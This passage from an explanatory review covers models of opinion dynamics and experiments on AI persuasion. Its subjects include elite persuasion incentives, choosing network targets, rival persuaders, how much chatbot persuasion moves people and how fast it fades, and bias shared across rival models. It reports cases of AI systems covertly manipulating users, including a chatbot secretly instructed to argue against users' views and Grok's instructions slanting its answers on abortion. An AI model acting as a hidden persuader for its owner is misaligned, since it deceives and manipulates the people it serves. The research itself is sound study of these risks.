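4. The elite gains H if it gets the policy it wanted. Support then stays where it is until the next period.

The cost of persuasion is convex, so moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much. In a two-period example, getting the policy it wants is worth 1 to the elite, moving support by 10 points costs 0.1, and moving it by 20 points costs 0.4. The elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second period, and it counts second-period gains and costs at 90% of their value.

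In the last period, an elite that already has a majority does nothing. If only 30% support the policy it wants, it raises support to exactly 50% at a cost of 0.4, because going further would cost more and gain nothing. It would move support by at most about 32 points, the distance at which the cost equals the gain of 1. Kunievsky calls this distance Δ.

In the first period, suppose the elite wants policy 1 and 70% of the public agree. It could leave things alone and win. But there is an even chance that it will want policy 0 next time and have to pay 0.4 to bring support for policy 1 down to 50%. The expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. If it lowers support to q now, its expected cost is

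10·(0.7 − q)² + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10·(q − 0.5)²

The cost is smallest, at 0.124, when q ≈ 0.64. The elite therefore pays to reduce support for its winning policy, because two small shifts in opinion cost less than one large shift, and support near 50% costs little to shift in either direction.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves public support away from 50%, and holds it at 50% once it gets there. This is true for any symmetric convex cost of persuasion, with no limit on the number of periods. The pull toward 50% is stronger when the elite is more patient or has more at stake. Even a well-meaning government would have this incentive if it expected to need public consent for unforeseen measures.

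According to Kunievsky, cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards 50%, but the argument for this claim is weaker. The proof compares two costs of persuasion today while holding fixed the value of starting tomorrow at a given level of support. If AI also makes persuasion cheaper tomorrow, the elite has less reason to move support towards 50% in advance. In the two-period example, the effects of cheaper persuasion today and tomorrow cancel exactly, and the elite lowers support from 70% to 64% whether a 10-point move costs 0.1 or 0.03.

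As the cost of persuasion falls, the elite tries to change opinion across a wider range of public support levels. When support is at 70%, it acts only if a 10-point move costs less than about 0.36, and at 90% only if the move costs less than about 0.09. The range also widens in Kunievsky's simulations over many periods.

### Why two rivals might do the opposite

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in power, and only the one in power can change opinion. Elite A governs first and knows that B will overturn any majority it dislikes if support is within Δ of 50% (between 18% and 82% in the example). An even split now helps B, which can choose the policy without having to change opinion.

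With 70% support for policy 1, A does better by raising support to 82%, although doing so lowers its payoff by 0.135. The larger majority is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to A, because half the time A will still want policy 1 in the next period and B will not find it worthwhile to overturn it. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. The lock is only partial because the same majority benefits B if A comes to want policy 0.

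The table shows what A does in the first period at different costs, again starting from 70% support:

| Cost of moving support by 10 points | A rules alone | A expects B to rule next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Stays at 70% | Stays at 70%, already out of B's reach |
| 0.20 | 64% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 64% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 64% | Stays at 70%, since no lock is possible |

As persuasion gets cheaper, B can shift opinion further, so A needs a larger majority to deter it. Below a cost of 0.04, B could profitably overturn even a unanimous public, so A gives up on deterrence. In Kunievsky's simulations of many periods, large majorities last unless persuasion is cheap, in which case the public ends up evenly split even with rival elites. Competition between elites therefore preserves agreement only while persuasion remains fairly expensive, and advances in AI could make it too cheap for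 that. Unlike the one-elite result, this pattern comes from simulations with one particular cost formula.

It also matters that the parties take turns in office. Rival AI companies would all be persuading the public at once, more like the competing assistants in the earlier sections.

### Polarisation as an even split

Kunievsky defines polarisation as closeness to a 50–50 split, whereas elsewhere in this text it means division into groups with distant opinions. A public can be evenly split without its opinions being far apart. Without AI, the two communities settle at 0.264 and 0.536. If everyone above 0.5 votes in favour, the public splits exactly in half and Kunievsky's measure is at its maximum. It would be just as high if the communities stood at 0.01 and 0.99.

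The elite has no reason to push the two halves apart. It wants a majority that is easy to change, and people near the middle should be easier to move from one side to the other than committed opponents. On a continuous scale, a single elite may do best with a large group of lukewarm people around 0.5, whom most people would call moderate. Kunievsky notes that other researchers measure polarisation by the distance between groups or by hostility towards the other side, and presents the paper's own definition as a convenient choice for a model with two options. The result is better read as a forecast of close votes than of extreme opinions.

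The results also depend on the assumption that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. Suppose that 70% is the natural level of support and that innate opinions cause half of any shift to fade before the next period. An elite that rules alone then lowers support only to 66%. An elite that expects a rival would have to raise support to 93% to keep it out of the rival's reach later. That costs 0.54 and gains only 0.45, so the elite no longer tries.

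Conversation can also undo an even split. Under DeGroot's rule, the communities that start at 0.2 and 0.6 both end at 0.40, so a public that was half in favour becomes unanimously opposed. An elite that wanted a close vote would have to keep persuading people to maintain the split.

### Choosing whom to persuade

An owner with a clear aim still has to choose whom to target. Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013), in *Opinion maximization in social networks*, study a campaign that can convert a fixed number of people in a Friedkin-Johnsen network and chooses them to make the average expressed opinion as high as possible. A converted person expresses an opinion of 1 from then on, whatever their friends think.

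The choice of target matters even in a group of ten. Suppose one person, the hub, is friends with the other nine, who know only the hub. Everyone has an innate opinion of 0 and gives it the same weight as one friend's opinion. If the campaign converts the hub, fixing the hub's opinion at 1, the other nine settle at 0.5 and the group's average is 0.55. If it converts one of the others instead, the average is only 0.18. Converting three of them raises the average to 0.47, which is still less than converting the hub alone.

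Gionis and colleagues explain the general case with a random walk. The walk starts at any person and, at each step, either moves to a friend of the current person or stops at the current person's innate opinion, with probabilities set by the weights. The starting person's settled opinion is the average of the values at which such walks stop. Every walk that reaches a converted person stops there, at a value of 1. Good targets are therefore people reached by many walks that would otherwise stop at low values. A second convert adds less than the first if the first already stops the same walks.

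Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But because of these diminishing returns, a campaign that adds people one at a time, each time choosing the person who raises total opinion the most, will reach at least 63% of the highest possible total opinion.

On small networks, including a karate club of 34 people, all the methods Gionis and colleagues tried for choosing whom to convert gave similar results. They then simulated a campaign to promote data mining among computer scientists, using networks of 45,329 and 635,585 co-authors. Converting the people with the lowest opinions did very poorly, and converting well-connected people did much better. In the smaller network, a method that considered both connections and opinions did best. In the larger one, well-connected people already tended to have low opinions, so also considering opinions made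 no difference.

They also show that if the campaign changes innate opinions instead, and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion rises by the same amount wherever the target is in the network. An AI that changed people's private beliefs would therefore gain nothing from targeting influencers, while one that recruited permanent advocates would gain a great deal.

The problem for campaigners is that they do not know people's innate opinions. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) give a method for choosing targets that work well even in the worst case consistent with what the campaigner knows. The method takes minutes on networks of a million people, and errors in the opinion data hurt it much less than they hurt standard methods.

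### Winning a majority instead of raising the average

The choice of target changes again when the aim is to win a vote. Gionis and colleagues prove that adding friendships cannot change the average opinion when influence runs equally both ways. New friendships can still change who wins. If the two communities mixed freely instead of taking 10% of their influence from each other, they would settle at 0.34 and 0.46. The average would still be 0.40, but the share of people above 0.5 would fall from half to zero. A platform could therefore decide a close vote through its friend suggestions without promoting any opinion.

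*Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) studies a campaign that tries to push the median opinion past 0.5 by changing only how stubborn selected people are. Making supporters immovable and opponents easily swayed can be enough, even though nobody's innate opinion changes. An assistant that repeats people's innate opinions back to them in effect makes them more stubborn, so doing this only for one side's supporters would be a version of the same campaign.

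Winning a majority is harder than raising the average opinion, because a recruit may raise a large group from 0 to 0.49 without winning any votes. Ristache and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, unless a whole class of hard problems turns out to be easy. Even so, their methods flipped the median in many real Twitter networks by changing a small percentage of users. In one network of 3,902 people, the average opinion was 0.51 but the median was 0.85. The network links are real, but Ristache and colleagues assumed a starting stubbornness of one half for everyone and inferred innate opinions from posts. The results show that close contests can be fragile in this model, but they are weaker evidence of how many people a real campaign would need.

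### Choosing when and where to place a message

Timing starts to matter when people ignore distant views. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) poses the "campaign problem", in which eleven voters start with opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a confidence range of 0.15. In each period, a campaigner states one opinion, sincere or not, and voters within range treat it like any other voter's opinion. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 on election day.

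With no campaign, three voters end up there. Sending the message 0.5 in all ten periods also wins three, because it draws the voter who started at 0.4 up to 0.46 in two rounds, just out of range of the voter who started at 0.3, and everyone further out is then cut off. The same happens on the other side. But Hegselmann and colleagues found a series of ten messages that wins all eleven voters. Most of these messages sit at the edge of one voter's range, where they pull that voter hardest, and they target voters in no visible pattern.

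This is the clearest case of strategy mattering more than volume, since the same number of messages can win three voters or all of them, depending on the plan. Good plans are hard to find. A genetic algorithm with 500 candidate plans and 250 generations never won more than nine voters, and planning up to five periods ahead won eight. Proving that six messages cannot win more than six voters took about 33 hours of computing. In another group of 11 voters, with random starting opinions, a two-message campaign could win five voters but a three-message campaign could win only three. Under DeGroot's rule, by contrast, the computer found the best plan in seconds.

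The perfect plan depends on knowing every voter's exact opinion. Hegselmann and colleagues once thought they had found a plan that won ten voters, but it won four when they repeated the calculation without rounding errors. A real campaigner's errors in measuring opinions would be far larger than those rounding errors, and precision would also help less if voters' confidence ranges had no sharp edge. An AI that talks to each voter could measure opinions better than a broadcaster can and correct its plan as it goes, which might recover some of the perfect plan's advantage.

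### When rivals choose their targets too

Unlike the opposed outlets that Out and colleagues modelled, the persuaders in *Strategic influence in social networks* (Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) choose their targets. Two persuaders with fixed and opposite opinions each pick one person to influence in a DeGroot network, and each tries to pull the average opinion its own way. When the persuaders are equally strong, they tend to make symmetric choices. Otherwise, the stronger one targets central people and the weaker one targets people who are easy to influence. A small AI company might therefore do better by targeting isolated users than by competing for the best-connected ones.

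*Dynamic competition over social networks* (Mandel and Venel, 2020) lets rivals change targets as the contest goes on. If both are patient enough, each can guarantee the same long-run average opinion without knowing when the contest will end. When both have little influence, their best targets are people with well-connected friends, not only those with many friends. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) extends the contest to any number of persuaders, each of which divides a limited budget of influence across the network to bring the average opinion close to its own position.

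These games use averaging rules and have no AI systems in them. In Kunievsky's model, AI only makes persuasion cheaper and makes it easier to predict which policy an elite will want next. None of these studies solves the game that rival chatbots might play, in which each adapts its messages to people who ignore views far from their own. Hegselmann and colleagues left open how to define that game and whether a moderate or a radical position would make winning easier.

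## How people respond to persuasion by AI

Every forecast so far has relied on assumptions about how much weight people give an AI and how they respond to views far from their own. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments large enough to estimate both. In most of them, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups, and one percentage point is a shift of 0.01 on the models' opinion scale.

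### The effect of one conversation

In the largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. A conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points on average, or 15.2 points if they disagreed at the start. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimates rise to 15.9 and 26.5 points.

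A 200-word message by the same model shifted people's views about two thirds as far as a conversation did. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found that AI-written messages changed views on issues as divisive as a ban on assault weapons (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). A slanted summary at the top of a search page could therefore have much of the persuasive effect of a chatbot conversation.

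Personalization helped AI persuaders surprisingly little. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model information such as the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, the persuasive effect grew by less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are some evidence against the idea that an AI becomes much more persuasive by adapting to each user, although neither team told its models to start close to the user's view and move gradually.

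To use these figures in a model, we also need to know how an AI compares with a human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran text conversations with 6,923 people and paid the human persuaders bonuses for success:

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
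| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI was more persuasive than coached debaters because it wrote more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. An AI persuader's weight therefore depends on how much people are willing to read.

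AI isn't always more persuasive than the alternatives. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. The model was older than the best ones in the 2026 comparison, but chatbots still compete with television as well as with people who persuade by text.

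### From an effect to a weight

The models need a weight, not a number of points. Suppose a person at 0.4 talks to an AI that argues for 1.0 and moves to 0.43. They have covered 0.03 of a distance of 0.6, so they have given the AI a weight of

w = 0.03/0.6 = 0.05

In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, w equals (1 − λ)·a, the AI weight after stubbornness has reduced it.

We can do the same division for the British experiments if we assume where people started. If the average participant began at 0.5 and the AI argued for 1.0, an effect of 9.4 points gives w = 0.094/0.5 ≈ 0.19. If those who disagreed began at 0.25 on average, their effect of 15.2 points gives 0.152/0.75 ≈ 0.20. A conversation with a persuasive AI would then move people about a fifth of the way to the position it argues for.

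The AI's position is also an assumption. If people take the AI to be arguing for 0.8, the average effect implies a weight of 0.31. At the low end, the debates run by Jiang and colleagues shifted opinions by 0.12 points out of a distance of 3.46. That implies a weight of about 0.03, and the true weight could easily be zero.

Repeated contact adds up only if the effect lasts. Let r be the share of the distance to their innate opinion that a person drifts back in each period:

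new opinion = x + w·(p − x) + r·(s − x)

The person stops moving when the two pulls balance, after moving a share w/(w + r) of the way from s to p. With w = 0.05, that is half the distance if r = 0.05 and 9% if r = 0.5. Halving the rate of fading r has the same effect as doubling the weight w. The long-run shift under a shared assistant follows the same formula, with r = λ and w = (1 − λ)·a.

### How long the effect lasts

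One month after the British conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, the AI had raised donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional canvassers had. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

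If 60% of an effect fades in a month, how often people talk to the AI matters enormously. With w = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Frequency of persuasive conversations | Fading between conversations, r | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.6 | 25% |
| Weekly | 0.2 | 50% |
| Daily | 0.03 | 87% |

These figures treat persuasion and fading as simultaneous. With a month between conversations, a person would really swing between about 12% and 29%.

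The table probably overstates how fast a whole population would drift back, because participants in an experiment return to friends who never spoke to the AI and who help pull them back. Suppose people have a stubbornness of 0.2 and split their remaining weight equally between their own current opinion and their friends' opinions. A lone participant then loses 60% of a shift in one period, while a population that has shifted together loses only 20%. At w = 0.2, this slower loss doubles the share of the distance closed from 25% to 50%.

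The evidence doesn't fit a single rate of fading. If the effect faded by 60% each month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points in ten months, but 1.9 points remained. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Most of the shift seems to fade within weeks and a small part much more slowly, as if the conversation had slightly changed the innate opinion.

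That small part could matter more than the rest. If 15% of every shift became permanent, each conversation with w = 0.2 would move the innate opinion by 3% of the remaining distance. After 23 conversations, the innate opinion would be halfway to the AI's position, even if the rest of each shift faded. Over a few months, such a population would behave as the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts, but over several years it would behave more like DeGroot's. No experiment has lasted long enough to show whether the part that remains after ten months is permanent, and its estimated size ranges from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

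### Averaging, a confidence range or repulsion

Rival AI persuaders can cancel each other out or split a population, depending on how the effect of persuasion changes with the distance between a person's opinion and the persuader's. Averaging models predict that people who start further away move further. In models with a confidence range, people beyond some distance don't move, and in models with repulsion they move away from the persuader.

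Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested all three on Dutch students. In their first experiment, 89 students saw another person's opinion on an issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own. The shift towards the other person's opinion grew roughly linearly with distance, by about a third of a point for each extra point. Students moved away from the other person's opinion mainly when they already agreed with it.

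In the second experiment, 100 students met partners whom the researchers had tried to make unlikeable, for example by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game. The students' opinions moved away from those of such partners 8.7% of the time and from those of ordinary partners 7.4% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a fairly weak test of repulsion, because the students still rated the partners meant to be unlikeable 57 out of 100 on average, against 60 for the others. Hostility between political camps is surely stronger.

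The AI experiments also point towards averaging. In the British study, people who disagreed at the start moved further than the average participant. In the comparison with human persuaders, 48% of those who opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. A narrow confidence range would have prevented these shifts. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their view than in the other chatbots, but it shifted their opinions more.

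Other evidence suggests that persuasion weakens when opinions are too far apart. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that early studies in social psychology found that opinion change increased linearly with the distance between a person's opinion and the message, but later studies found that it rises only up to a point and then falls. Starnini and colleagues describe a survey experiment on the redistribution of wealth in which people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the other person.

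A peak like this can appear even if people have no confidence range, because the people furthest from a persuader at one end of the scale are also the most extreme. *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data* (Carpentras, Maher and colleagues, 2022) found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than neutral people. Suppose an AI argues for 1.0, and neutral people move 20% of the way towards it while extreme opponents move 5%. Someone at 0.5 moves by 0.10 and someone at 0.05 by less than 0.05, so the effect falls with distance although nobody has a cut-off.

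The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Extreme people who are merely stubborn would move little towards any persuader, even one on their own side of the centre, whereas people with a confidence range would respond to a persuader that started near their opinion. An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by giving people with the same opinion AIs that argue for different positions. In the model that Carpentras and colleagues built from their data, opinions stayed diverse, and populations that began unpolarised became polarised.

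The distance between two people's opinions may also matter less than their confidence. Peralta and colleagues describe an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's view. Their choice depended on which of the two was more confident, not on how far apart their opinions were. In the second Dutch experiment, too, 58% of people kept their opinion after first seeing their partner's.

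An average weight of 0.2 could mean that everyone moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's view, or that one person in five adopts it completely while the rest ignore it. The average opinion would be the same in both cases, just as it is in the DeGroot and voter models, but in the first case opinions would cluster, while in the second the population would divide into people who adopted the AI's view and people who kept their own.

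In an online game described in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022), 257 players looked for a hidden dot using one reliable clue of their own and a second clue that was sometimes false. When the two clues were close together, players compromised about as much as a model of rational updating predicted. When the clues were far apart, players behaved more as if they were choosing between them. Unlike in most political arguments, there was a correct answer and players knew how reliable each clue was.

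Repulsion has the weakest support. Starnini and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them content from the other side. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), a follow-up to the Dutch experiments that they also cite, found only weak signs of repulsion, when strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. If such cases are common in politics, an AI that people associate with the other party could move their opinions further from the position it argues for, and none of the five basic rules allows for that.

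A milder reaction is better established: people are less persuaded by an AI they think is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. But in the writing experiment that The Star reported, telling people about the bias made no difference. Perhaps people discount an AI more when it openly argues with them than when it completes their sentences. In a model, this discounting would lower the AI weight for some groups of people, regardless of how far their opinions are from the AI's.

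### Persuaders on both sides

In the large AI experiments, each person heard an AI argue for only one side of an issue, so none of them directly tests whether opposing AIs cancel each other out. A direct test would assign one group an AI that argues in favour, a second group an AI that argues against, and a third group both in random order. If a person at 0.5 gives each AI a weight of 0.2, averaging predicts that they move to 0.60 after hearing the AI in favour and then to 0.48 after hearing the AI against, or that they end at 0.52 if the order is reversed.

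The order in which the AIs speak could matter more than that. In the Dutch experiments, a second exposure to the same partner had much less effect than the first, even in the experiment where the second exposure included persuasive messages. Takács and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the constant weights in most opinion dynamics models. If the same holds for rival AIs, and the second to speak gets only half the weight, the person in the example ends at 0.54 and the first AI keeps some of its gain.

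Evidence from people who meet two opposed sources is older and doesn't involve AI. Peralta and colleagues summarise experiments, and an accompanying model, in which groups were exposed to two opposed leaders with fixed opinions. The groups first moved quickly towards their own average, as if the leaders were not there. They later drifted into a lasting disagreement that depended on the leaders. A short experiment with two AIs might miss this later effect.

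We can estimate from the one-sided experiments how evenly matched rivals are likely to be. In one part of the British study, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 moved them 9.1. If two parties each used one of these models on equally large audiences, their weights would be about 57 to 43. Like the 55 to 45 advantage in the earlier example, this gap would almost certainly decide the majority in a large voter model and barely matter under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

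When equally capable AIs argue opposite sides, one may also have the harder side to argue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had chatbots argue against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. In open debates, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) against the idea, and opponents moved 0.22 in favour. For these effects to cancel out, the side in favour would need about twice as much contact, or a better persuader.

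When people hear several sources at once, the voter model gives each side influence in proportion to its share of contacts. According to Starnini and colleagues, some experiments find that a minority has more influence than its share, and others find that it has less. A small AI company would have disproportionate influence if the first result holds, and its larger rival would if the second does.

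### When nobody has to listen

Participants in most of these experiments get paid to have the conversation, so Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product, had people use it for four weeks, and then assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

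Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1), and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 0.12). The open conversation had about the same effect as those in the other large experiments, so neither the chatbot nor the topic is likely to explain the small effect of hidden persuasion.

The hidden persuader had few opportunities to make its argument, even though the researchers had picked a topic, basic income, that comes up in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of the group's conversations.

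Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument shifted the opinions of even those people who received it by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open debate. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further. The effect also did not grow across the weekly surveys. One reason may be length, since each conversation included only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 words in the open debate.

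If people began an average of 0.6 away from the chatbot's position, the open conversation had a weight of about 0.2. With a weekly fading rate of 0.2, the hidden persuasion result implies a weight of about 0.005 per week, a fortieth as much. For the two communities with an average innate opinion of 0.4, an assistant at 0.8 with a weight of 0.005 would raise the average to 0.41 in the long run, while a weekly open debate with everyone would raise it to 0.60. Most of the disagreement about how much AI will change opinions is about which of the two weights is closer to ordinary use.

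The smaller effect isn't an upper limit, because the chatbot was instructed to be discreet, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. But a more forceful chatbot would be easier to notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the platform as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. An owner who raises the AI weight too far may reach fewer people.

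People could also start political conversations with AI themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss the election about once every 20 weeks, and most of any effect would fade between those discussions.

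The few who talk politics often are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. A model that gives everyone the weight measured in conversations people were paid to have would then be wrong about most people, who would rarely meet the persuader, and about those who met it often, who would give it less weight than the average participant did.

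## Whether many AI persuaders act as many or as one

Each experiment so far measured how one AI moves one person, but a population may use dozens of AI products and read posts from thousands of automated accounts. Their combined effect depends on their positions and reach as well as their number. Under the averaging and copying rules, a thousand accounts that all push an opinion of 0.8 have exactly the same effect as one account with their combined weight. An assistant with a hundred million users has far more reach than a thousand accounts that nobody follows. Rival assistants can cancel each other out only if their positions differ.

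### How independent rivals have to be

Suppose each assistant's position differs from 0.4, the average innate opinion in the two communities, by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single assistant with an AI weight of 0.1 then shifts the long-run average opinion by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.038. If ten assistants share that weight equally and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the shift falls to 0.012. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the assistants were trained on similar material, it is 0.034, almost as large as for one assistant.

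The same calculation gives the number of independent, equally used assistants that would produce the same spread:

effective number of persuaders = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)·H]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two assistants' errors, and H, the sum of the squares of the assistants' shares of use, measures how concentrated use is. Ten equally popular assistants have H = 0.1, and three with hypothetical shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have H = 0.38.

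| Correlation, ρ | Three unequal assistants | Ten equal assistants | A thousand equal assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

How concentrated use is among a few assistants matters a great deal when their errors are independent, but the effect nearly disappears when they tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the effective number of assistants cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many companies enter the market.

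### Similar biases in rival models

The best evidence on ρ comes from the post-editing experiments that Tsirtsis and colleagues ran before they built their network model. They tested nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on posts about 13 topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. Five automatic classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 to 1 before and after the edit, and the difference between the two scores measured the model's bias.

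On the Twitter posts, one of the Gemma models pushed opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other families had largely similar biases, although a few models had no clear bias on some topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the families resemble each other because their makers trained them on much the same internet data.

If that pattern holds for the assistants most people use, choosing a different company's product would change a person's AI weight but not the direction of the pull. The test doesn't show that it does, because eight of the nine models are open-weight and several of them are small. The scores also come from classifiers, not human readers.

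Asking chatbots for their opinions would not settle whether they act as many persuaders or as one. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with its editing bias. The models expressed a positive view of atheism when asked directly, yet their edits tended to move posts against it. Two products could therefore give different answers to a survey and still edit in the same direction.

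In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues attribute part of the similarity between models to the training that makes them helpful and safe. This training rewards uncontroversial answers and so narrows the range of ideas a model will express. They worry that people who rely on a few similarly trained models will have fewer ways of describing a problem, though they don't expect populations to convert to one ideology. They also point out that competitors can see and contradict a misleading newspaper article, but conversations with a chatbot are private, so rival AI companies would find it harder to correct each other even if they wanted to.

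They concede that companies seeking scientific discoveries have a reason to make their models more varied. But they doubt that this incentive applies to everyday conversation, government communications or legal work, where users often prefer consistent and cautious language.

### One line of instructions on X

An owner can also make a product diverge from its rivals. One example is X's "Explain this post" feature, in which xAI's model Grok adds context to users' posts. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run produced three claims, 1,170 in all, and another language model classified each claim's stance.

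Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

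They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. Only the one telling Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" clearly drove the slant. Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it they found no statistically significant bias in either direction. The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016, so it can't show how Grok treats current arguments about other issues.

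Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar evidence when they added an ideological viewpoint to a post-editing model's instructions. The model's biases moved in the expected direction, and its lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The correlation between rival products therefore depends partly on their owners, any of whom could bring a product's biases closer to a rival's or further from them by rewriting a sentence of its instructions.

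### Agents that share a model

Correlation is more direct when many agents run on the same language model. An operator can tell each agent to hold a different opinion, but they may not keep those opinions. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 statements, such as whether the distribution of wealth is fair. They tested six models and every combination of starting opinions on a five-point scale. For most models, both agents moved quickly towards a position that depended on the topic, often within one round.

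Leaving out two smaller biases, their model of an agent's change in opinion resembles the averaging rules:

change in opinion = α·(partner's opinion − own opinion) + β·(b − own opinion)

The position built in by the model's training is b, α is the strength of the conversation, and β is the strength of the pull towards b. The α terms cancel when the two agents' changes are added, so the pair's average opinion moves towards b by a fraction β of the remaining distance, whatever the agents argue.

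Suppose, for illustration, that two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8 and share a built-in position b of 0.9. If each is pulled toward the other with strength α = 0.1 and toward b with strength β = 0.5, they move to 0.61 and 0.79 in one round. Their average rises from 0.50 to 0.70, although they began on opposite sides. In the experiments, both pulls weakened over the rounds, so agents did not always reach b.

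In most of the models, the built-in position influenced the agents more than the conversation did. Grok was an exception, as its two agents stayed about as far apart as they began. Training can also change the built-in position. After Brockers and colleagues trained versions of one model on Telegram messages with different views of climate change, including misinformation, the position its agents drifted towards changed accordingly. Separate instructions would not be enough to make a thousand agents hold a thousand different opinions, but getting them all to agree would take very little effort.

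Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, simulated larger networks of agents debating whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Agents agreed more easily when they often met opponents and stayed divided when they mostly met allies, much as the classical models predict for people. But two language models gave different results in comparable networks, so agents from several companies may act less like a single persuader than agents from one company.

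### Accounts, posts and reach

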